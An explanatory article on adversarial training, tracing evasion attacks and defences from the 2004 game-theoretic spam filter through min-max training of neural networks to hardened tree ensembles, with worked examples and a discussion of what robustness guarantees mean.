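# Adversarial training from the 2004 spam filter to deep networks: how it works and what it does not guarantee

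## Evasion attacks, training against them, and what a guarantee would be

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A program attacks the current classifier, training adjusts the classifier to cope better with those attacks, and the cycle repeats. The idea dates from a 2004 spam filter, and researchers have since applied it to malware detectors, image recognition and language models. Classifiers trained this way usually resist attack better than those trained in the ordinary way. It is less clear how much of that resistance anyone can prove, partly because people use the word "guarantee" for several different things.

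### Classifiers and evasion attacks

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, using examples whose correct labels are known. The loss measures the classifier's error on an example. It is near zero when the classifier gives the right label with high confidence and large when it is confidently wrong. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training examples, with the expectation that later inputs will resemble them.

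Attackers break that expectation. A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Suppose "prize" has weight 2, "free" has 1.5, and "meeting" and "minutes" have −1 each. A message with "free" and "prize" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then changes "prize" to "pr1ze", which the filter has never seen and gives no weight, and adds "meeting" and "minutes" at the bottom. The total falls to −0.5, and the message gets through, still readable. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli of research on attacks against machine learning, describes both misspelling "bad" words and adding "good" ones. An attacker who wants to change as few words as possible starts with those that have the largest weights.

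This is an evasion attack: a change to an input at the time of use that makes a trained classifier get it wrong. The changed input is an adversarial example. (Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, are a separate problem.)

Images are open to the same kind of attack, with changes that are much harder to see. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 conference tutorial, Mądry and Kolter showed a photograph that a classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. After they added a faint noise pattern, chosen to mislead the classifier and scaled by 0.005, the classifier labelled it "airliner" with 99% confidence. Training a neural network uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. To find such a pattern, an attacker can compute the same kind of gradient for each pixel of the input, then change the pixels in the direction that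 raises the loss.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

To train against attacks, the designer must first decide which attacks to defend against. The perturbation set, written $S$, contains the changes the designer assumes the attacker can make to an input. Its size is the budget, written $\epsilon$. For images, the usual set lets each pixel move up or down by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses pixel values from 0 to 1, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Other sets might include rotations and shifts of an image, or any change to malware that leaves the program working. Mądry and Kolter called the choice of set an important question and then put it aside, as much of the research does.

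Given the set, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem, of a type that statisticians had studied since Abraham Wald. For $n$ training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a model with parameters $\theta$ and a loss $L$, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta,\ y_i).$$

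The inner maximization finds the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on each input, with the model held fixed. The outer minimization chooses the model parameters that make the resulting average loss as small as possible. Because the maximization is inside the minimization, the attacker moves second and knows all the model's parameters.

In practice, training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. For each batch of training examples, the procedure runs a simulated attacker on every example, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked inputs, and adjusts the parameters a little. The attacks have to be recomputed each time because an attack on an earlier version of the model may not work on the current one. Two kinds of simulated attack are common for neural networks. A one-step attack follows the gradient once, moving every pixel by the whole budget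 in whichever direction raises the loss. A multi-step attack takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step would leave the perturbation set, moves back to the nearest point inside it.

### A case where the worst attack is known

Finding the worst attack on a two-class linear classifier requires no search. In this example, the score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a positive score means class +1. With weights (2, −3), the input (0.5, −0.2) has a score of 2 × 0.5 + (−3) × (−0.2) = 1.6, so the classifier correctly predicts class +1.

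Now suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The first weight is positive, so lowering the first coordinate to 0.4 reduces the score by 0.2. The second weight is negative, so raising the second coordinate to −0.1 reduces the score by another 0.3. The score falls from 1.6 to 1.1. No allowed change can lower it further, because the coordinates contribute separately and each has moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. The label does not change, and it would stay the same under any limit below 0.32, which is 1.6 divided by 5, the sum of the weights' sizes.

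The same reasoning works for any number of coordinates. The attacker can take exactly $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ off the score, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to train logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, directly on its worst case. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1 and a constant $b$ in the score, the worst-case loss on one input is

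$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y\,(w\cdot x+b)\right)\right).$$

In the example the attack raises the loss from about 0.18 to 0.29. The formula no longer contains the inner maximum and is now a convex function of the weights, which standard methods minimise reliably. The formula resembles $L^1$ regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin.

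A different perturbation set gives a different penalty. If the attacker in the example could change the two coordinates by only 0.1 in total, the best plan would be to change only the second, and the score would fall by 0.3. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the straight-line distance moved, the score would fall by about 0.36. Biggio and Roli point to a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that establishes this correspondence for linear support vector machines, another standard classifier. Choosing a penalty on the weights therefore means choosing which attacker to defend against. The limit can also differ from one training example to the next, as in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020).

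The linear case also partly explains the pig example. If the input has $n$ coordinates and the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of coordinates, and an image has thousands of pixels, so the total can be large even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, while an attack makes every change push the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99% with a budget of 0.25 per pixel.

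### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Deep networks have no such formula, so a simulated attacker has to search for a damaging change. Some other allowed change may do more damage than the one it finds. The loss an attack achieves is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The two-coordinate classifier shows how this can mislead. If the budget is raised to 0.35, the worst attack lowers the score by 1.75, to −0.15, so an adversarial example exists. A poor simulated attacker that changes only the second coordinate lowers the score by 1.05, to 0.55, which makes the input appear safe.

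A proof of safety needs an upper bound on the damage, a figure that no allowed change can exceed. Suppose someone doesn't know the two weights exactly but knows that neither is larger than 3 in size. Then the damage can't exceed six times the budget. At a budget of 0.25 that is 1.5, so the score stays at 0.1 or above and the input has a certificate, which is a proof that no attack in the perturbation set changes the prediction on it. At a budget of 0.3 the bound is 1.8, which is too loose to prove safety, although the true worst score is 0.1 and no attack would succeed. Testing with a weak attack can lead to the opposite error, because an unsafe input looks safe when the attack fails to change its prediction.

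The chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* in Kolter and Mądry's online tutorial lists three ways to handle the inner problem: search for an attack (a lower bound), solve the problem exactly, or relax it into an easier problem whose answer is provably at least as large (an upper bound). Solving it exactly for every example during training takes too long, so the usual form of adversarial training uses the lower bound, while certified training minimises an upper bound so that certificates can be issued afterwards. Interval bounds are used in certified training. Smoothing can also produce certificates, which hold with a stated probability.

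In the tutorial's experiment, a small network trained normally on MNIST misclassified about 1% of test digits, and 71% after a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1. Adversarial training reduced the second figure to 2.8%, so the network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget, was about 97%. The error stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% when the attack used one step, twice as many steps, a different step size or random starting points. These results are encouraging, but each figure is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the chapter raises the possibility that someone will later invent a better search.

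A model's gradients can become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist, a condition known as gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model looks robust. Biggio and Roli note that attackers can easily get around this by computing gradients on a substitute model and using the resulting adversarial examples against the original. This is why it is important to test a model with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of its particular defence.

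### Five things a guarantee could mean

One possible guarantee is that the retraining procedure eventually settles. In game theory terms, each side keeps making its best response to the other's current move until they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) proves a result of this kind for one algorithm, assuming that the loss is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the attacker's changes. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Settling also guarantees little on its own, because a procedure with a weak simulated attacker may quickly settle on a model that a better attacker would break.

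Another is that the simulated attack is the worst one. This holds in the linear case. For neural networks, the loss usually has many separate peaks, and *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) treated it as an open question whether the standard multi-step attack reliably reaches the top of even one. Mądry and colleagues started that attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height, but conceded that this did not rule out isolated peaks that were much higher. The training step also depends on finding the worst attack, because the theorem that justifies using the gradient at the attacked input (Danskin's theorem) strictly applies only when the attack is the exact maximum.

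By a guarantee, most people probably mean that the model withstands every allowed attack on the inputs it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues observed that a small worst-case loss ensures this by definition, since the loss is then small for all allowed changes. Under the usual loss for classification, any misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.07, then at most about a tenth of the training inputs can be open to attack. This bound requires the true worst-case loss, so an average of 0.07 against a simulated attacker does not establish it.

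Robustness on the training inputs is of little use if it doesn't carry over to new ones, such as the mail a spam filter will receive tomorrow. Ordinary classifiers are also less accurate on new data than on training data, but Mądry and Kolter showed a much larger gap for adversarially trained networks. A certificate for a training image doesn't cover new images, each of which would need its own.

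Last, a guarantee might cover attacks outside the assumed set, but this kind has the least mathematical support. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey, states that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. The Kolter and Mądry tutorial treats it as obvious that a model trained on one set of changes will do poorly against a completely different one. Certificates have the same limit. In the two-coordinate example, a proof for changes of up to 0.1 does not cover an attacker who can make changes of 0.4.

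### The judgement of 2018

In their survey, Biggio and Roli call adversarial training defences "heuristic, with no formal guarantees on convergence and robustness properties". They are referring to three lines of work: the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues, retrained repeatedly on simulated attacks; the early adversarial training of deep networks by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues; and the hardening of decision trees and random forests, classifiers built from chains of yes-or-no questions, by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph.

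It does not obviously cover the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, which Biggio and Roli discuss a paragraph later under robust optimisation, an approach they present as a more efficient alternative to game-theoretic methods. The distinction is not sharp, because they cite the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues in both places. They also don't claim that better theory solves the problem. The game-theoretic methods come with conditions under which a unique equilibrium exists, but these assume that each player knows everything about the other, and real attackers may have different goals from those in the model. The survey ends with what Biggio and Roli call "unknown unknowns", attacks that no designer thought to simulate.

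The verdict covers two properties, convergence and robustness. Convergence means that the procedure settles. "Robustness" could have any of the other four meanings, and a theorem or experiment about one of them may not apply to the rest. The following sections therefore test the verdict against each of the five meanings separately, beginning with the spam filter.

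## The 2004 spam filter that anticipated its attacker

By 2004 naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, was the standard way to filter spam, and spammers had learned to get past it by changing their wording. Whenever designers caught up with one trick, spammers moved to another, and someone had to rebuild the filter by hand. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to automate part of that work. Existing methods for data that drift over time didn't allow for drift that depends on the classifier, which happens when spammers change their messages in response to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled filtering as a game and derived the best move for each side.

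### The game and the payoffs

The game is between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can alter spam but not legitimate mail, incurs a penalty for every change, and gains something each time a spam message gets through. In the experiments the gain was 20 and the penalty for adding a word was usually 1. The penalty also represents lost sales, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. If the spammer can't disguise a message for a total penalty smaller than the gain, the spammer leaves it unchanged. This limit serves the same purpose as the budget in later work on images, since the perturbation set contains only the changes that the spammer considers worth the penalty.

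The filter gains 1 point for each message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocks. Unlike the min-max problem, this game is not zero-sum, because the spammer's gains do not equal the filter's losses.

Naive Bayes estimates from training mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, then treats the words as independent within each class. With + for spam and − for legitimate mail, the log-odds that a message $x$ is spam are a sum with one term per word:

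$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

This makes it a linear classifier, like the word-weight filter described earlier. The payoffs set its threshold for blocking a message. With a penalty of 10, blocking a spam message raises the filter's payoff by 2 (from −1 to 1), and blocking a legitimate one lowers it by 11 (from 1 to −10). The filter should therefore block only when the odds of spam are above 11 to 2, a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the required probability is 99.8%.

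### The cheapest successful disguise

Dalvi and colleagues call the amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the threshold its gap. The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes it. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the spammer changes feature $i$ to value $v$ and 0 otherwise, let $W_{i,v}$ be the cost of that change, and let $G_{i,v}$ be the amount it takes off the log-odds. The problem is then

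$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i,v}W_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,v}G_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v}\ \ge\ \text{gap},\qquad \sum_v\delta_{i,v}\le 1 .$$

This is an integer program, because the spammer either makes each change or doesn't. It is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues got around this by rounding the log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and uses the stored answers to solve larger ones. Each small problem here is to find the minimum-cost way to lose $w$ units using only the first $i$ features. Finer rounding can give any desired precision but takes more computing time.

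Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0, and the spammer can add three words that lower the log-odds by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, each at a cost of 1. In units of 0.1, the message must lose 30, and the words remove 12, 10 and 9. The first two words remove only 22, so the spammer needs the third, which leaves 21. The first word can't remove 21 alone, so the spammer also needs the second, which leaves 11. The first word removes the rest. The lowest-cost disguise therefore uses all three words. It costs 3, which is worthwhile for a gain of 20, and puts the message 0.1 below the threshold.

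When every word has the same cost, the spammer can add words, starting with the most valuable, until the message passes. The program matters when costs differ. For example, if each letter costs 0.1, a twelve-letter word worth 3.1 closes the gap at a cost of 1.2, but two five-letter words worth 1.6 and 1.5 close it at a cost of 1.0.

If no change lowers the log-odds by more than 1.2 per unit of cost, a spammer limited to a total cost of 20 can lower them by at most 24, and so cannot get a message with a larger gap past the filter. Dalvi and colleagues used a rule of this kind to skip searches that could not succeed. Apart from rounding, their simulated attacker finds the lowest-cost successful attack, which meets one of the five meanings of a guarantee, but only when the filter is naive Bayes.

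### The filter's reply

The filter now has to classify messages that the spammer may have altered. The overall share of spam stays the same, and so do the probabilities of legitimate messages, which the spammer can't touch. Only the probability of seeing a given message when it is spam changes. Let $A(x)$ be the message the spammer sends in place of an original spam message $x$. The new probability of a received message $x'$ is the sum over all the originals that would have become $x'$:

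$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +).$$

The sum includes $x'$ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The filter uses the new probability in the usual calculation and chooses the class with the higher expected utility.

The original message in the example could have contained none, one or two of the three words, with the spammer adding the rest to disguise it. That makes seven possible originals. An eighth already contained all three words, so it passes the ordinary filter without a disguise.

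Suppose each of the three words occurs in 10% of legitimate messages. Their values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 then imply that they occur in about 3.2%, 3.9% and 4.3% of spam. Among spam messages, the version without the first word is about 30 times as probable as the version with all three. Leaving out only the second word gives a factor of about 24, and leaving out only the third gives about 22. When several words are left out, their factors multiply. The eight versions together are about 18,000 times as probable as the disguised message alone. This raises the log-odds by 9.8, from 0.1 below the threshold to 9.7 above it, so the filter blocks the message.

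A real message has far too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues proved a theorem that shortens the search. If a set of changes is the lowest-effort way to disguise some original, a version of that original that already contains some of those changes leads to the same disguised message. The filter can therefore find the relevant words by removing them one at a time. Summing over only the versions with one word missing gives a lower bound on the sum over altered originals, and a product formula gives an upper bound. In the example, the lower bound, together with the unaltered version, still raises the log-odds by about 4.3, which is enough to block the message. The lower bound also worked well in the experiments.

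The spammer in the model would never send the original message undisguised, since a disguise costs only 3. The formula therefore gives the undisguised message a spam probability of zero, and the filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues noted that this stops the filter from blocking legitimate messages that resemble plain spam. But a lazy spammer who sends the original unchanged would also get through.

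The method described so far does not retrain the filter. The filter keeps the word frequencies it learned from clean mail and uses the simulated spammer only to correct one probability each time it classifies a message. Biggio and Roli, however, describe the 2004 method as "iteratively retraining the classifier on the simulated attacks", and many later accounts of adversarial training start from a similar description.

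### Results on two mail collections

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Dalvi and colleagues divided it into ten parts for cross-validation, testing each filter only on mail it had not been trained on. The simulated spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, add words at 0.1 per letter, or replace words with synonyms from WordNet, an English lexical database, at 1 each. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed.

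| Attack | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Words added, priced per word | Ordinary | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Words added, priced per word | Aware of the spammer | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Words added, priced per letter | Ordinary | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Words added, priced per letter | Aware of the spammer | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 413 | 414 |
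| Synonyms | Aware of the spammer | 164 | 196 | 229 |

With a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. Against the same attack, the aware filter missed 93. The spammer has no reason to alter the 94 messages that already pass, so the aware filter seems to have caught nearly all the messages the spammer disguised. The synonym attack got fewer messages past the ordinary filter (408) but more past the aware filter (164).

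The aware filter blocked no legitimate mail in the word-adding tests, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two messages. With a penalty of 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, the average payoff per message is about 0.54 for the ordinary filter without an attack and 0.89 for the aware filter under attack. One blocked legitimate message accounts for nearly all of this difference, so it doesn't show that the attack helped. With a penalty of 10, a single message affects the average much less, and the payoffs are 0.93 for the ordinary filter before the attack, 0.66 after it, and 0.94 for the aware filter.

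More than half of the 1,431 messages in a second collection, Email-Data, were spam. The attack pushed the ordinary filter's average payoff below zero, but the aware filter again caught a large share of the spam. Both filters did only slightly worse on Email-Data when trained on Ling-Spam instead, so the result doesn't depend on training and test mail coming from the same source.

In all these tests, though, the spammer had the gain, the permitted changes and the penalties for making them that the filter was built to expect. The results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against a spammer who behaves differently.

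### Repeated play and the words that swapped roles

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. At the start of each round, the spammer fits a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions, works out the best disguises against that model and applies them to the original test messages. The filter responds as before. The procedure then trains a new naive Bayes model on the attacked messages, using the filter's decisions as labels, and starts the next round from that model.

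This part of the paper, which retrains on simulated attacks, comes closest to what people now call adversarial training. It differs in that the filter supplies the labels, so the next model learns from any spam the filter missed as an example of legitimate mail. The spammer's attack is also optimal only against a naive Bayes copy of the filter. Dalvi and colleagues defended the use of copies by showing that they performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

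When the spammer added words to messages in the Ling-Spam dataset, the filter and the spammer never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

Suppose "grammar" and "syntax" are the strongest signs of legitimate mail, followed by "conference" and "abstract". The spammer adds "grammar" and "syntax" to every message. Both words are now common in spam, so the next model, trained on these messages, stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then goes back to the original messages and adds "conference" and "abstract" instead. This makes "grammar" and "syntax" rare in spam again, so the following model treats them as good signs and stops relying on "conference" and "abstract". The spammer can then return to the first pair. The cycle repeats because each model is trained only on the latest round, which doesn't include the spam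 from the round before.

The procedure visibly failed to settle, which supports the 2018 judgement on convergence more strongly than a missing proof would. Later researchers proved that repeated retraining can cycle. However, the aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, so the defence was still useful.

### Testing the assumptions

The method assumes that the spammer and the filter's designer know everything relevant about each other. The spammer knows every word probability in the filter, and the designer knows how much the spammer loses by each change to a message and gains by getting it through. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

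In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker already knows the filter. Real attackers have to learn about it from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. In their model, the spammer starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, and can send test messages to see whether the filter blocks them. The spammer tries to find a way past the filter that requires few changes to the message, which can be done without reconstructing the whole filter.

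Their algorithm for word features starts from the message that passes and lists every word in which it differs from the spam the attacker wants to send. It undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. It also tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one, and stops when neither step works. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any linear filter, the result needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If some disguise needed fewer than half as many, one of its changes would be worth more than the two weakest changes in the current message, and the algorithm would have made the swap. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Discovering which words matter to a filter can be computationally intractable, but the attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise without knowing that.

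They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The attacker could guess only common English words, a small part of the filters' 290,000 features. The attacker never found a starting point in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against the other filter. In the remaining runs, more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst was 50% above it. The attack took many test messages, with a median between 9,000 and 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list.

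So full knowledge is an exaggeration, but not a large one if the filter stays the same and the spammer can send enough test messages. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), another study by Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words without feedback from the filter didn't work against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still help after someone retrains it.

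Their objection concerns what the spammer knows. The assumption that the filter knows the spammer is harder to defend, because the sum over originals depends on it. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues kept the sum but weighted each original by the probability that an uncertain spammer would turn it into the received message. They estimated those probabilities by simulating many spammers with different preferences. If the filter had full knowledge of the spammer, every weight would be 0 or 1, as in the 2004 filter. When the test spammer behaved as expected, the weighted filter and the full-knowledge version performed about equally well. When the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed widely from those assumed, the full-knowledge version lost accuracy and the weighted filter did better, staying above 87% in every test. On Ling-Spam, with at most two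 added words per message, the ordinary filter missed all the spam and the weighted filter missed about 6%. The weighted filter takes more computing time, since each received message needs its own simulations.

Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer thinks the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. If the spammer in the worked example knew about the aware filter, they could defeat it by adding two more words, worth, say, 0.7 and 0.6. With all five words added, the message is 1.4 below the ordinary threshold, and it would stay below if any one of them were removed. The filter looks only for disguises with no unnecessary changes, so it finds no altered originals to add to the sum, uses the ordinary probability and lets the message through. The added words reduce the spammer's gain by 5 instead of 3, which still leaves a net gain of 15. The repeated game didn't test this attack, because the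 spammer there continued to treat each filter as naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues left the problem of a spammer who plans for the aware filter to future work.

The last important assumption is that no one has tampered with the training mail. Many filters learn from incoming messages, so spammers can influence the training data through the mail they send. Biggio and Roli mention work by Nelson and colleagues in which training on spam filled with words common in legitimate mail caused a filter to block legitimate mail. The 2004 method has no defence against this because its response to the attacker starts from word frequencies that are assumed to be clean.

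The one-shot filter makes the choice with the highest expected payoff if the spammer behaves as described, the word probabilities are right and the filter can compute the sum accurately. This guarantee covers only average results against one particular spammer. It is not a certificate, because it doesn't rule out other changes the spammer could make to a message, as an example with two extra words shows.

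### Why the filter doesn't play an equilibrium

The paper contains one theorem about equilibrium, for a binary cost model in which the spammer can either turn one message into another at a cost of 1 or can't do so at all. Dalvi and colleagues state that this game always has a Nash equilibrium and that finding it takes time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They left out the proof for lack of space.

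The result is little help to a filter designer. The calculation requires the exact probability of every possible message, and the number of possible messages doubles with each word in the vocabulary, reaching about $10^{30}$ at 100 words. The theorem also doesn't cover the word-adding game, where the spammer's penalty grows with each added word. Even when an equilibrium exists, players who take turns making best responses may never reach it.

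They gave two reasons for not computing equilibria in the general game. First, the number of strategies is enormous, because a filter assigns a label to every possible message. With $n$ words there are $2^n$ messages and $2^{2^n}$ filters, which is 256 filters for three words and more than 4 billion for five. The best general algorithms they knew of could take time exponential in the number of strategies. Second, an equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent also plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic for spammers. Standard game theory provides no method for playing against an opponent who makes mistakes.

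Dalvi and colleagues left open when games between a classifier and an attacker have equilibria in general, and when repeated play converges to one. Dritsoula et al. (2017) later analysed Nash equilibria in one such game. Instead of looking for an equilibrium, Dalvi and colleagues followed the order in which they thought the contest really unfolds, with an ordinary filter first, then an attack on it, then a reply to that attack.

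## Hardening tree ensembles against evasion

Dalvi and colleagues could compute the disguise for a spam message that took the least effort because naive Bayes adds up one term per word, so each change shifts the score by a fixed amount. Many fraud and malware detectors instead use decision trees, where the effect of one change can depend on what else the attacker has changed. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest change to an input that evades a large collection of trees. They then trained trees against a faster, less thorough version of that attack.

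### Trees and the missing gradient

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, for example checking whether a pixel's value is below 0.4. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total decides the class. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data, so that their errors partly cancel. Boosting builds trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier trees, which stay fixed.

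A small change to the input usually crosses no threshold in any tree, so the ensemble's total stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a feature does cross a threshold, the total can jump, and the gradient doesn't exist there. An attacker therefore can't use the gradient to find adversarial examples, even though some may be very close to the input.

### The exact attack

The thresholds also make an exact search possible. If the trees compare a feature with $K$ thresholds, its possible values fall into $K+1$ intervals, and all values in an interval have the same effect on the ensemble's output, so the attacker only has to choose an interval for each feature.

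Kantchelian and colleagues illustrated this with a tree that has three splits and two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The first split tests whether $x_0$ is below 2. If it is, the score is −2 when $x_0$ is below 1 and 1 otherwise. If $x_0$ is 2 or more, the score is −1 when $x_1$ is below 1 and 2 otherwise. The input (0, 3) scores −2, and the attacker wants a score of at least 0.

Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be 1 when the answers to the three questions, in that order, are yes, and 0 when they are no. Let $l_1$ to $l_4$ mark the leaf that the input reaches. To change as few features as possible, the attacker solves

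$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{p,\,l}\quad & 1-p_1+p_2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1\le p_0,\qquad l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1,\\
& l_1+l_2=p_0,\qquad l_1\le p_1\le 1-l_2,\qquad l_3\le p_2\le 1-l_4,\\
& -2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective counts changed features. It is 0 for the original input, where $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$. Raising $x_0$ to at least 1 adds 1, as does lowering $x_1$ below 1. The constraint $p_1\le p_0$ rules out contradictory answers, since any number below 1 is also below 2. The other constraints match the answers to a leaf and require the new score to have the opposite sign. Raising $x_0$ to 1 solves the problem with one changed feature and a score of 1. Raising it to 2 also changes one feature, but an attacker minimizing straight-line distance would choose 1.

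This is a mixed integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. When a solver finishes, it has found the smallest successful attack and proved that no smaller one exists. If that attack is larger than the budget, the result certifies that no attack within the budget can succeed on that input.

For a single tree, an attacker could check every leaf. In an ensemble, one input has to reach the chosen leaf in every tree, and those choices can conflict. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete, by encoding the standard logic problem 3-SAT as an ensemble. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

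Suppose the logic problem has 13 clauses. Each becomes a tree that outputs −13 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 1 otherwise. If every clause holds, the total is 13. If any clause fails, the total is at most −13 + 12 = −1. An efficient way to find an input with a positive score would therefore solve the logic problem efficiently, and finding the nearest such input is at least as hard. Unless P equals NP, then, no method is fast on every ensemble, but the solver handled the ordinary ensembles in the study in acceptable time.

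### The fast attack

Training needs an attack on every example in every round, which is too much work for the solver. The fast attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest in the attacker's favour. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with depth 4 can contain 15,000 splits, so trying every possible change on every tree could take 15 million tree evaluations per step. Kantchelian and colleagues avoided this by going through each tree once, recording which one-feature changes would lead to each leaf and abandoning a branch as soon as reaching it required two changes.

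The fast attack is greedy, so it can miss combinations of changes. If a tree's output changes only when two pixels change together, neither change helps alone, and the search may never try the pair. The attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage.

### Adversarial boosting

The experiments used 28-by-28-pixel MNIST images of handwritten 2s and 6s, with 11,876 for training and 1,990 for testing. Kantchelian and colleagues measured robustness on 100 test digits that every model in the main comparison classified correctly. They used four distances: the number of changed pixels, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any one pixel.

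The ordinary tree ensembles were accurate but were the least robust on all four measures. The solver computed exact distances for the trees and the linear classifiers, so the comparison between them is reliable. For the neural network and a support vector machine with curved boundaries, the researchers had to use search, which may have missed smaller attacks.

To harden the boosted trees, the researchers attacked the current ensemble before adding each new tree. For each of the 11,876 training digits, the fast attack changed up to 28 pixels to make the score as wrong as possible. The researchers considered 28 changes too few to make a person mistake a 2 for a 6. They added the attacked digits, with their correct labels, to the original ones and fitted the next tree to this doubled set. In the next round, they replaced the attacked digits with new ones computed against the enlarged ensemble.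 Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million attacked digits, though no tree was trained on more than 24,000 images. The trees also needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate.

Test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, or from five errors to four on 1,990 digits. The difference is so small, and the researchers had tuned all the models directly on the test set, so the result shows little except that hardening did not noticeably hurt accuracy. Resistance to few-pixel changes improved much more, moving the trees from last place to first, ahead of the previous leader, a support vector machine.

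On the other three measures, however, the hardened trees did clearly worse than the original trees. Training against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount made the ensemble easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

The hardened ensemble's loss of robustness on the other measures is better established than its gain against few-pixel changes. The solver had not finished on the hardened ensemble after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the fast attack's answer and took the best result after an hour. The true smallest attack may be smaller than the one they found. Because the distances for the ordinary trees were exact, any such error would make the reported gain too large and the reported loss too small.

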